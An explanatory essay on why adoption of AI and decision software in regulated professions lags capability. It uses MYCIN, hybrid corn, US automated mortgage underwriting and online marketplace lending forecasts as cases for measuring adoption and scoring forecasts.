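# Why AI adoption in regulated professions lags capability, and how to forecast it

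## What counts as adoption, and why it can trail capability

In medicine, law, lending, insurance and financial advice, software has often been able to do a task years before many people relied on it. An early example is MYCIN, a program built at Stanford University in the 1970s to choose antibiotics for serious infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford infectious-disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, who were given the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists graded all the prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, and the best of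 them reached 62.5%.

Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80. Still, the program did at least as well as the people a hospital would have called in for advice.

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by its builders, explains why. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a string of questions, many of them about lab results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take half an hour or more. Most doctors also seemed content with how they already chose antibiotics. The builders had stopped active work on MYCIN by late 1978, before the evaluation appeared in print, and within five years new drugs had made its knowledge base out of date.

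No regulator, lawsuit or suspicious patient held MYCIN back. Yu and colleagues listed the legal questions as still open, and nobody got far enough to answer them. The case is a good reason to check for other causes before blaming a delay in a licensed profession on licensing.

### What makes a profession regulated

In a regulated profession, the law allows only people with specified qualifications to practise or to use the professional title. Besides qualification requirements, *Directive 2005/36/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), the EU law on recognising qualifications across borders, mentions rules on professional standards, ethics, supervision and liability.

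The practitioner usually owes the client a duty as well. In the United States, an investment adviser is a fiduciary, who must put the client's interests first. The *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises advisers, divides that obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest and monitoring it throughout the relationship. A supervisor can inspect practitioners and punish breaches, and liability determines who must pay or face discipline when a decision causes harm.

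Some of these obligations fall on a firm and others on a named person, and the difference matters for software. A company can register as an investment adviser and run a program under its own registration, but a medical licence belongs to an individual doctor, who can lose it.

### Capability, adoption and who decides

Capability is what a system can do on a task when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that task. Adoption is the share of real cases, customers or money that people handle with the system, and an adoption figure is useless unless readers know what it is a share of. The adoption lag is the time from when a system can do a task acceptably to when it handles a stated share of that task.

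Published figures seldom fit these definitions exactly. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people used Claude at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% and the observed share was 33%. Authorising drug refills was among the feasible tasks, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The gap is real, but its size is uncertain. The 94% rests on 2023 estimates, not tests, of whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task. The 33% covers only Claude and gives half weight to work in which the model only helps.

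User counts measure adoption even less directly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents the argument that AI adoption is already fast by historical standards, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. That figure counts how many people tried a product, but doesn't measure what share of loans are decided or contracts reviewed with AI.

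The more important distinction is between assisted use and unassisted decisions. In assisted use, the system drafts or recommends, and a licensed person decides and answers for the result. In an unassisted decision, the system's output takes effect with no person reviewing that case. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* draws a similar line, defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The word "meaningful" matters because a clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it contributes little to the decision.

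Software labeled autonomous can still need a doctor's approval. The American Medical Association (AMA), whose codes US doctors use to report their services, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous in *CPT Appendix S*, which its panel revised in May 2026. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own conclusion, but the category has three levels. At the lowest level, a doctor must still accept or reject each recommendation, so the use is assisted. At the middle level, the doctor has a chance to stop an action before it happens, so whether the use is assisted depends on whether anyone checks. At the top level, the software acts by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes.

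In *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the AMA counted 43 codes classified under the CPT AI taxonomy, up from one in 2021. A code lets doctors report a service, but the number of codes doesn't show how many patients receive those services.

Different measures of adoption can give very different figures for the same software. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. Its software recommends approval or refusal for 700 of them, and the other 300 go straight to staff because their files are incomplete. A loan officer reviews and decides 680 of the 700. The remaining 20, all small renewals for existing customers, go through on the software's output alone. The vendor can truthfully advertise 70% adoption, but the software decides only 2% of applications. If those 20 average $5,000 and the average across all applications is $20,000, the software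 decides 0.5% of the money.

*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) builds this distinction into an economic model. It uses *a* for the share of cases that use AI and *h* for the expected number of paid human reviews in each such case, with a maximum of one. If *h* is the fraction of AI cases that a person reviews, the unassisted share is *a*(1 − *h*). For the lender that is 0.70 × (1 − 680/700), or 0.02. If the lender dropped its review rule, the unassisted share would rise from 2% to 70% with no change in the software, and the vendor's figure would stay the same.

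### The adoption curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which gives an S-shaped curve. The standard formula is the logistic:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

A(t) is adoption at time t. K is the adoption ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off, and is hard to estimate from early data alone. The midpoint m is the date at which adoption reaches half of K, and r sets how fast adoption rises. The same curve follows from assuming that adoption spreads by imitation, dA/dt = rA(1 − A/K), so that it speeds up as there are more users to copy and slows as it nears the ceiling. With K = 60%, r = 0.5 and m in year 10, adoption is about 3% in year 4, 30% in year 10 and 57% in year 16.

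The economist Zvi Griliches applied the curve to American farming. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted it to the use of hybrid seed in each state and district, which let him compare places using three numbers: a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he explained the speed in plain terms. At a speed of 1.00, use in an area rises from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years, and at 0.5 the same rise takes eight.

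Hybrid corn is a useful baseline because farmers didn't need a licence to plant it, but its adoption still varied widely by region. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. Griliches warned against blaming the southern farmers. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so much of the apparent lag came from the lack of a suitable product. Similarly, a medical or legal tool that has passed its tests on one population or in one jurisdiction may not yet be capable in others, so the adoption lag can't be measured from the same date everywhere.

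Ceilings also differed between areas. Most of the Corn Belt reached nearly 100%, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota levelled off at 30% to 60% because the seed was not profitable on poor land. Griliches found that profit explained most of the variation between areas, and he noted that better hybrids could raise a ceiling. K is therefore an estimate of the ceiling for a given product under given conditions, and it can change if either does.

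### How regulation, distrust and liability slow adoption

Friction is anything, other than a lack of capability, that slows or caps adoption. Cost and weak demand are examples, as with MYCIN and corn. Regulated work adds three more frictions, and they operate differently.

Regulation can forbid a use, delay it or make it more expensive. Until 5 February 2026, UK data law prohibited wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions. Such a ban keeps the adoption ceiling near zero for decisions AI makes alone, but does not restrict AI that helps a person decide. Emma Erskine-Fox describes the new regime as "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

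Delay moves the midpoint of adoption later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that health-care AI which matches human diagnosticians in research often needs three to five more years before widespread use. Regulatory approval accounts for only part of that period, which also covers fitting the tool into clinical work and training doctors. They put the spread of AI coding assistants among software developers at one to four years from release. The two periods start at different events and their ranges overlap, so subtracting one from the other would not give the delay caused by regulation.

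Mandatory human review is the most common added cost, and the professionals who earn fees from reviews often help set the rules. In Fooken and colleagues' model, a provider's gain from each AI case is the saving from assistance minus the income lost on reviews that no longer happen. If the saving is 0.25 and the margin on each review is 0.50, providers gain 0.25 per case while the software only assists, but lose 0.25 once it replaces the review. The same group can therefore support a tool and oppose its better successor. The model is theoretical and these values are illustrative, so it cannot establish anyone's motives. US radiology bodies did support assistive AI and oppose autonomous reading in 2020, but the reason they gave was uncertain performance, which is a good reason if true.

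Distrust makes customers or professionals decline a usable tool. Some distrust fades with evidence, and this kind lowers the speed of adoption, r. Iowa farmers planted only a small part of their land with hybrid corn when they first tried it, and Griliches argued that people discover an advantage sooner when it is large. A settled preference instead lowers the ceiling on adoption. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) suggests that lawyers are likely to put their own expertise ahead of AI output, and that some clients prefer no AI at all.

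It is also easy to overestimate how much distrust slows adoption. When MYCIN's builders surveyed doctors in the early 1980s, the doctors ranked the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advice-giving program, and MYCIN had that ability.

Liability slows adoption when someone must bear a loss that they cannot price or pass on. Suppose a program makes a harmful error in one case in 10,000 and each error costs $500,000. The expected loss is $50 a case, and a firm that saves $80 a case can buy insurance and go ahead. But if all anyone knows is that the error rate lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, the expected loss could be anywhere from $5 to $500 a case, and a cautious firm will wait or keep a person in the loop.

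A software vendor may promise to indemnify a law firm, but *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* points out that such clauses do not absolve the lawyer. Fooken and colleagues note that liability law tends to favour a doctor who follows the standard of care over one who follows an AI recommendation. A doctor may therefore be legally safer ignoring good advice from the software, at least until using it becomes the standard of care.

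### How to test a forecast against the record

Researchers disagree about how long such frictions last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the view that approval, liability and organisational change will delay adoption however capable the systems become. The opposing view is that sufficiently capable systems could overcome their own deployment bottlenecks, which would make the historical pattern a poor guide. Past forecasts cannot settle this disagreement, but they are evidence about the first view if each is assessed using the same questions.

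Judging an adoption forecast requires knowing what quantity it predicted and by what date, who made it and what they stood to gain, what happened on the same measure, and what held adoption back. A vendor raising money has reasons to predict adoption too early, while a trade body protecting its members' fees has reasons to predict it too late. If the forecast was about unassisted decisions, assisted use reaching 70% does not make it true. The best evidence of what held adoption back is a dated change, such as the removal of a rule. If use then jumps with the same software, the rule was holding it down. If use doesn't change, the explanation is probably cost, demand or overstated capability.

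MYCIN fails at the first step because there is no forecast to score. Yu and colleagues, who included the program's builders, wrote that it "could be a valuable resource" for doctors with limited experience of certain infections, but they gave no share and no date. There is better evidence about what held MYCIN back, because the same group went on to build ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer chemotherapy. ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes at a terminal and replaced a paper form that doctors filled in by hand. It went into limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic in May 1981, with doctors free to change any recommendation. Medical licensing and malpractice law still applied, which suggests that inconvenience had been the main obstacle to assisted use. Neither program provides evidence on whether anyone would have let a computer prescribe alone.

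## Automated mortgage underwriting in the United States since 1994

Unlike MYCIN, automated mortgage underwriting had a forecast of its adoption. In the 1990s Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from American lenders, expected use of its underwriting software to reach 80% to 85%, and enough usage figures exist to check that forecast.

### What a mortgage underwriter decides

A mortgage underwriter decides whether a home loan is worth the risk. *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004) breaks this decision into three parts: whether the borrower can afford the monthly payments, whether they are willing to pay debts on time, and what the house is worth as security.

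In the early 1990s people still did most mortgage underwriting by hand, checking each application against a set of cutoffs. One cutoff limited the loan-to-value ratio, the loan as a share of the house's value. Another limited the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments, usually to 36%. An application that met every cutoff was easy to decide. If it missed one, the underwriter had to judge whether something else, such as a large down payment, made up for it. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) points out that mortgage defaults are rare, so an individual underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn how to weigh one risk against another.

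Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae are government-sponsored enterprises that buy mortgages from lenders or swap them for securities they guarantee. This gives lenders money to lend again. A loan that fails the two companies' guidelines is harder to sell and therefore worth less, so many lenders followed the guidelines even for loans they planned to keep.

### How Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter worked

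Freddie Mac began piloting its system, Loan Prospector, with several lenders in early 1994 and released it publicly in 1995. Fannie Mae put its own system, Desktop Underwriter, into production in June 1995.

A lender's employee entered details of the borrower and the loan on a desktop computer. The software combined them with credit records obtained electronically from the credit bureaus and sent back an evaluation. A mortgage executive quoted in American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* put the wait at four minutes.

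For most conventional loans (those without federal insurance or a federal guarantee), Loan Prospector returned one of two results. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution" sent the file to a human underwriter, who could still approve the loan. Desktop Underwriter produced two recommendations, one on the borrower's credit and one on whether the loan met Fannie Mae's eligibility rules (McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, *Desktop Underwriter*, 1997).

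An "accept" was therefore close to an unassisted decision on credit risk, although people still collected the documents and closed the loan. A "caution" led to assisted use at most. Loan Prospector could not reject a conventional borrower, so a person still made the harder and more contentious decision to turn someone down.

Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector looked alike to a lender but at first applied different rules. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, while Loan Prospector applied new rules that Freddie Mac had derived from statistics on how past loans performed. Desktop Underwriter adopted very similar rules around 1997.

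In February 1993, Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began running an underwriting system that its developers had built by observing expert underwriters. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that loans the system approved needed no further review. Foote and colleagues call copying underwriters a dead end, because it reproduced their reasoning without checking whether that reasoning predicted default.

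Loan Prospector's formula was secret, but Freddie Mac published a one-page scorecard for a lending program aimed at underserved borrowers, which gives an idea of the new rules. The scorecard assigned risk units to each feature of an application, and a loan with 15 units or fewer passed. In one example from Foote and colleagues, a borrower has a 10% down payment, debt payments above 50.5% of income and an excellent credit score of over 790. The debts add 30 units and the credit score removes 16, so the loan passes with 14. A second borrower makes the same down payment and has debt payments below 32.6% of income, but a credit score of only 640. That score adds 17 units, so the loan fails. The old 36% limit on debt payments would have counted against the first borrower, not the second.

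### Whether the software was good enough

Freddie Mac compared the scorecard with human underwriters more or less by accident. Some time after 1994, it bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender and then found that their risks fell outside its guidelines. Staff used the scorecard to rate 700 of the loans in a few hours, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method rated about half of the loans as good enough to buy, but often not the same ones.

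Freddie Mac then followed the loans for three years. The foreclosure rate was almost three times as high for loans the scorecard had failed as for loans it had passed, and the rate of payments 30 days late was nine times as high. Loans that the human underwriters had rejected performed about the same as the ones they had approved.

Loan Prospector did better than the human underwriters on the same loans. The underwriters had accepted 51.6% of them, and the accepted loans became seriously delinquent at 1.04 times the rate for the whole sample. Loan Prospector's 1995 version accepted 44.8%, with a delinquency rate about a fifth of the sample's. The 2000 version accepted more than 87%, with a rate 0.70 times the sample's.

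The loans came from one lender and one program, and Freddie Mac was judging its own product. The lender had already approved every loan, so the reviewers never saw the applications that any underwriter would have refused, where human judgment might have looked better. Even so, the gap is large enough that it is reasonable to date the capability to about 1995, at least for ordinary conventional loans, and to measure the adoption lag from then.

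### The forecast and the record

*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports two versions of the forecast. In one, Freddie Mac expected use of Loan Prospector to settle eventually at 80% to 85%. In the other, both companies expected to reach that level by 1999. The second is easier to score because it has a date.

In the first half of 1997, lenders put less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system. The two companies' annual reports, which Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compiled, give the share of each company's loan purchases that went through its own system:

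| Year | Fannie Mae (Desktop Underwriter) | Freddie Mac (Loan Prospector) |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |
| 2002 | 60% | 60% |

On this measure, the dated forecast missed by at least 30 percentage points at Freddie Mac and 41 at Fannie Mae. Usage then levelled off at around 60% and never reached the forecast range.

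Company representatives gave the trade press higher usage figures for Loan Prospector than the annual reports did: 54% rather than 22% in 1997, and over 75% rather than 50% in 1999. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that usage may have varied within each year and that some of the figures given to the press may have been projections. A forecaster who relied on the trade press in 1998 would have thought adoption was about twice as far along as the annual reports showed.

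Counts of submissions are no better, because many submissions evidently did not end in a separate loan. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Offers New Version of DU* reported more than 30,000 submissions a day to Desktop Underwriter and forecast that lenders would underwrite more than two million loans with it in 1998. At that rate, 250 working days would produce 7.5 million submissions.

The annual reports have the opposite problem, because they leave out lenders' own software. In the late 1990s both companies began agreeing to buy loans that some large lenders had underwritten with other systems. Norwest, for example, agreed to sell exclusively to Freddie Mac in exchange for being allowed to use an alternative to Loan Prospector. Such loans count as misses in the table even though a computer evaluated them. Pafenberg cites an industry estimate that lenders put about three-quarters of all 2002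 originations (newly made loans) through some automated system. Among larger community banks, reported use of the two companies' systems was around 85% in 2004. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan describe that figure as consistent with the original forecast, though it covers only one kind of lender.

Freddie Mac was badly wrong about how much of the market its own product would win by 1999. It was much closer on how widely automated underwriting would spread, although that took at least three years longer than the dated forecast allowed. A company that sells software has an obvious reason to treat these two predictions as one.

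Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that lenders used one of the two companies' systems for around two-thirds of all US mortgage originations in 2023. This figure isn't directly comparable with the older ones, including the 60%, because those are shares of the loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, while the 2023 figure is a share of all new mortgages, including those that neither company bought.

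These numbers count every loan that went through an automated system, including those marked "caution", so they don't measure the share of loans approved without a human underwriter. Freddie Mac said most applications got an "accept". If that was also true of the loans it bought in 2002, between 30% and 60% of its purchases had skipped manual underwriting because of Loan Prospector.

Adoption was slower for some types of loan. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages, often for buyers with small down payments. Inside Mortgage Finance reported that automated systems underwrote 29.9% of FHA loans in 2000, when the share was 56% at both Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that officials expected the FHA share to reach 40% the next year. Lenders that specialised in subprime loans, which go to riskier borrowers at higher rates, at first showed little interest in automated underwriting.

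Most of the delay in adoption came before 1997, when the software was already on sale but few lenders used it. Adoption was then fast. With a ceiling of 60%, Fannie Mae's figures rise from 15% of the ceiling in 1997 to 93% in 2000, a speed of about 1.5 on the logistic curve. Hybrid corn, at Griliches's speed of 1.00, took four years to advance slightly less along the curve. Calculating the speed requires knowing the ceiling, and in 1997 the companies thought it was above 80%.

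### Why lenders waited

Lenders told the trade press they were holding back mainly because of cost. In November 1995, a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 per loan. Lenders also had to pay for equipment and training, and they faced a learning curve. A representative of the lender InterFirst said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Another lender found no net saving after licensing and usage fees, though it accepted that the systems could lower costs when loan volumes were volatile.

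Freddie Mac claimed that Loan Prospector cut closing costs by $300 to $650 a loan. If those savings were calculated before the fee, a lender charged $400 would have ended up between $100 worse off and $250 better off on each loan, before paying for equipment or training. Many lenders could therefore reasonably have decided to wait.

The second obstacle was integration. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each used proprietary data standards, so a lender that sold to both had to format its data in two ways. Pafenberg describes a similar problem within lenders, where each department had bought or built its own software, and the system that processed applications did not share data definitions with the one that collected payments. In 1997 the trade magazine *Mortgage Banking* reported that lenders were not making full use of automated underwriting at the point of sale, partly because it did not connect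 to their back-end software.

The third obstacle was the two companies' rivalry. Freddie Mac would not accept decisions from Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, and Fannie Mae would not accept decisions from Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. A lender that wanted to compare offers from both had to run the loan twice and pay twice. Most lenders chose the system of the company that already bought most of their loans. Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60% of its business to Fannie Mae, called having two systems impractical and started with Desktop Underwriter. Choosing a system also tied the lender more closely to one buyer, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think this may have led some lenders to delay adoption on purpose.

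Professional distrust slowed adoption somewhat, mostly early on. Mortgage insurers had developed statistical scoring by the start of the 1990s and offered to underwrite loans for smaller lenders, but few accepted. Many lenders doubted that a score based on credit cards and car loans could predict default on a mortgage, where the borrower stands to lose a house. Some lenders and borrowers later complained that the new systems were black boxes, and in mid-2000 the two companies published limited information about the factors they used. By then the systems were evaluating more than half of the loans the companies bought, so secrecy cannot have hindered adoption much.

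The lenders did not complain about regulation, either a legal ban on automated approval or a rule that a person had to review each file. The case therefore gives little evidence about how long a prohibition delays adoption, but it does show that adoption can be delayed for several years without one.

### What persuaded lenders to adopt

During refinancing booms, when falling interest rates lead many homeowners to replace their mortgages at once, lenders used to hire large numbers of underwriters. Countrywide had started building its own system after what its developers called a "serious shortage of qualified underwriters" in an earlier boom. Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter were available by the next big boom, in 1998, and lenders told American Banker that such systems let them handle a refinancing boom without adding many staff.

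Johnson and Tzur-Ilan connect the sharp rise in usage in 1998 to this boom. The explanation makes sense, since lenders have more reason to pay a $400 fee when they would otherwise have to turn customers away. But usage rose by 13 points at Fannie Mae and 14 at Freddie Mac in 1998, then by 17 and 14 in 1999, so 1998 doesn't stand out. The boom may have pushed lenders to learn the systems, after which they had little reason to stop using them. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of improvements in the software, because Fannie Mae had changed Desktop Underwriter's rules only about a year earlier.

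The promise to buy the loan probably mattered more. Lenders could use a mortgage insurer's score to judge a loan's risk, but an "accept" from Loan Prospector meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan. Pafenberg dates the industry's serious interest in scoring to 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced their systems, even though mortgage insurers had been using scoring for several years. The two companies could also put pressure on lenders. In February 1995, for instance, Freddie Mac began requiring them to collect credit scores.

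The promise to buy a loan did not end the lender's liability, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can require the lender to buy back a loan that turns out not to meet their guidelines. They made more of these demands after house prices fell in the late 2000s. Lenders responded by following the rules more carefully, which Foote and colleagues think lengthened processing times. The size of the effect is uncertain because new disclosure rules arrived in the same period. Starting in September 2012, the two companies introduced time limits on buy-back demands for new loans and gave more guidance on which defects could lead to one.

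An "accept" thus removed much of the risk that the buyer would reject the lender's credit judgment at the time of sale. The lender could still have to buy the loan back later if it had been underwritten incorrectly, and the protection an "accept" gave in that case would have depended on the terms of the sale. This remaining liability seems to have made lenders slower and more careful, but they still used the software for about two-thirds of originations in 2023.

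Loan Prospector also let lenders make bigger loans. Lenders in the 1994 pilot reported that it allowed higher debt payments relative to income, and by 1996 some approvals reportedly had debt-to-income ratios as high as 72%. In the early years, these approvals generally went to borrowers with offsetting strengths, such as large cash reserves. Loan Prospector was well ahead of Desktop Underwriter in 1997 and 1998, and Desktop Underwriter caught up only after adopting similar rules. Lenders may therefore have wanted the new rules more than the automation, but other differences between the two companies could also explain this pattern.

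### Slightly faster closings and larger loans

Fannie Mae said it aimed to make a mortgage $1,000 cheaper and cut processing from eight weeks to five days. American Banker's *Automation to Make Loans Cheaper and Quicker* quoted a more ambitious forecast that borrowers would soon only have to enter a Social Security number.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan measured how much time the systems saved. They matched each lender that was already using either system at its public release in 1995 with three similar lenders that were not, then compared how processing times for home-purchase loans changed in the two groups. Closings became 3.6 days faster at the early Loan Prospector lenders and 3.0 days faster at the early Desktop Underwriter lenders. Refusals became about 11 and 6 days faster, respectively.

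A saving of three or four days is far less than seven weeks. The software shortened one step in a process that also involved appraisals, title searches and insurance. For a purchase, the closing date often depends on when the buyer and seller can move, so faster underwriting may not bring it forward. Refinancing has no moving date, and Foote and colleagues found a bigger change there. Average refinancing times fell sharply between 1995 and 1998 and were still about 10 business days shorter in the late 2010s than before 1995. They did not isolate the effect of automated underwriting, so other improvements may account for part of the fall.

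To measure the effect of the new rules, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared the early users of the two systems. Both groups automated at the same time, but only the Loan Prospector lenders switched to statistical rules. A lender's choice of system depended mainly on which company already bought its loans, so it is less likely that the more aggressive lenders had simply picked Loan Prospector. The comparison covered about 675,000 home-purchase loans made between 1992 and 1996 and matched borrowers by ZIP code and income group.

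At the Loan Prospector lenders, the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 22%. Average loan size rose by about 5% of income. The share of large loans did not change among loans that had to meet other underwriting rules, such as those with FHA insurance or those sold to Fannie Mae. If these lenders had just been pursuing growth, the share should have risen among those loans too.

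### The dispute over house prices

Borrowers who can take out larger loans can bid more for houses. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared ZIP codes by the share of 1993 loans that came from lenders that would become early users of Loan Prospector. Where this share was one standard deviation (4.4 percentage points) higher, house prices had risen by an extra 1.8% by 1996. Before the rollout, prices in these areas had not moved differently from prices elsewhere. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no effect when they ran the same test with similar lenders that had not adopted either system early.

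Foote and colleagues take a different view of the 2000s housing boom. They reason that looser income rules should most help people whose current income limits their borrowing, so mortgage sizes should rise fastest among lower earners. That happened in the 1990s, and homeownership rose most among young people with some college education, whose incomes were low but likely to grow. In the 2000s, mortgage sizes rose at about the same rate in all income groups, which suggests that buyers in every group expected prices to keep rising. An earlier version of their work, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting*, stated that the technology did not have large effects on house prices.

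The disagreement is largely about who received the extra credit and when. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that loan sizes rose across the income range. If so, an even rise in borrowing does not rule out looser lending rules as a cause. They also object that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the systems immediately, while usage figures show that adoption took several years and happened closer to the start of the boom. But their estimates by income group are imprecise, so a somewhat larger effect on low earners would still fit the data.

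The local estimate of 1.8% is well supported, but the national estimate is much less certain. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that gradual adoption could account for 16% growth in US house prices between 1993 and 2005, but this assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first few lenders and that local effects add up across the country. If every lender loosens its rules at once and the supply of money to lend is fixed, interest rates should rise and offset some of the effect. The two sides are also closer than they first appear, since Foote and colleagues suggested in another draft that automated underwriting may have allowed the boom to grow, because it let people borrow more based on mistaken beliefs about future prices.

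### What happened to human underwriters

There is little evidence on the number of human underwriters. The closest figure comes from Fannie Mae, which told American Banker that automated underwriting had raised productivity by 14% since 1995. If that figure is right, the same amount of lending would need about 12% fewer people. But Fannie Mae divided total lending by all employment in mortgage banking, so the figure covers far more than underwriters. Total lending also rises when many borrowers refinance, which would raise measured productivity even if the software had no effect.

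There is better evidence that underwriters' work changed. Some lenders reported running every application through one of the systems and giving underwriters only those it did not accept. In data from 2018 and 2019, loans that a system did not approve but the lender made anyway took about six days longer to close than loans that had not gone through a system.

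## Online and algorithmic consumer lending

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promised to buy the mortgages that their software accepted. The companies that began offering personal loans online in the mid-2000s had no such buyer. Their software could approve a borrower in minutes, but the companies still needed an investor or a bank to fund each loan, and their lending has risen and fallen with the supply of that money.

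### A way to fund loans and a way to choose borrowers

In marketplace lending, first known as peer-to-peer lending, a website offers loans to investors, who can buy all or part of a loan and lose money if the borrower defaults. A bank, by contrast, lends out its depositors' money and takes the loss itself. Zopa started the business in Britain in 2005, and Prosper and Lending Club followed in the United States in 2006 and 2007.

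In algorithmic lending, a statistical model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the lender uses the estimate to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Newer models use machine learning to learn from past loans how to combine hundreds of facts about an applicant.

Algorithmic underwriting and marketplace funding don't depend on each other. A bank can use a machine-learning model and fund the loans with deposits, and the first marketplaces screened borrowers very little. The venture capitalist Charles Moldow, who lent money through them in 2007, recalls in *A Trillion Dollar Market By the People, For the People* that up to half of the early loans failed. Forecasters in the 2010s still treated the two as one industry because the same companies sold both. A forecast of marketplace volume is therefore weak evidence of how many credit decisions software would make.

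There is reasonable evidence that the models worked by about 2015. Julapa Jagtiani and Catharine Lemieux, two Federal Reserve economists, found that the grades Lending Club gave its borrowers had a correlation of about 80% with the FICO score, the standard American credit score, for loans made in 2007, but only about 35% for loans made in 2014 and 2015. The later grades still predicted default well, so Lending Club was evidently using information that the FICO score left out. However, the economy was growing when those loans came due, which made this an easy test of the models.

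### The forecasts for 2020 and 2025

Moldow predicted that marketplaces would originate $1 trillion of loans worldwide in 2025. Foundation Capital's announcement of his paper (2014) gave the figure as "more than $1 trillion". He assumed that total lending, from mortgages to payday loans, would grow from $6.5 trillion in 2013 to $10 trillion, and that marketplaces would win 10% of it. He did not explain the 10%. Five leading American and British platforms had lent $3.4 billion in 2013, or about 0.05% of his total for that year. They expected to lend $8.8 billion in 2014, and would have had to grow by 54% a year for 11 years to reach $1 trillion.

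Foundation Capital, where Moldow was a partner, had invested in Lending Club since 2010 and had made its largest single investment in the company in 2013. Moldow disclosed this, but his firm stood to gain if other investors believed him.

Morgan Stanley made a more modest forecast, estimating that the industry would issue close to $300 billion a year worldwide by 2020, according to American Banker's *Marketplace Lending Around the Globe*. Mozo's *P2P lending to increase to $22 billion by 2020 predicts Morgan Stanley* gives the range as $150 billion to $490 billion. For the United States, Rivera (2016), in *Experts Comment on Future of Online Marketplace Lending*, gives the expected growth as 47% a year. The Milken Institute put 2014 originations at about $7 billion for consumers and $4.6 billion for businesses. At 47% a year, that combined $11.6 billion would grow to about $117 billion in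 six years.

Morgan Stanley also expected marketplaces' share of unsecured consumer and small-business lending in the US to rise from 1% to 10% in five years, as Mortgage Business' *Surging P2P sector picking up big four's scraps* reported. Forecasts of a new industry's future share land on 10% often enough to make the figure suspect. Morgan Stanley also had an interest in the industry, having led Lending Club's initial public offering with Goldman Sachs in December 2014.

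The two figures attributed to Goldman itself are too imprecise to score. PaymentsJournal's *The Rise of Marketplace Lending* (2020) attributes to the bank a projection of $386 billion in loans by 2025, but does not specify a country or whether the figure is annual. According to Dawn's *Shadow financing is threat to bank profits*, Goldman's analysts estimated in 2015 that non-bank lenders of every kind put at least $11 billion of US banks' $150 billion in annual profits at risk. That estimate measures profit at risk rather than loans made, so it cannot replace the first figure.

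### What the lenders originated

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university group that surveys online lending and crowdfunding platforms, put the worldwide total for 2020 at about $114 billion. That is less than half of Morgan Stanley's central forecast and below the bottom of its range. The US total was about $74 billion, compared with the $117 billion that 47% growth implied. Both totals include some crowdfunding and some companies that lend their own money, so the real shortfall was, if anything, larger.

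The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall. Dixit (2021), in *US digital lender originations expected to rebound strongly after painful 2020*, found that originations at major US digital lenders fell 36% in the first three quarters of 2020. But US lending was already below the forecast path in 2019, when the Cambridge total was a little over $50 billion and Morgan Stanley's growth rate implied about $80 billion.

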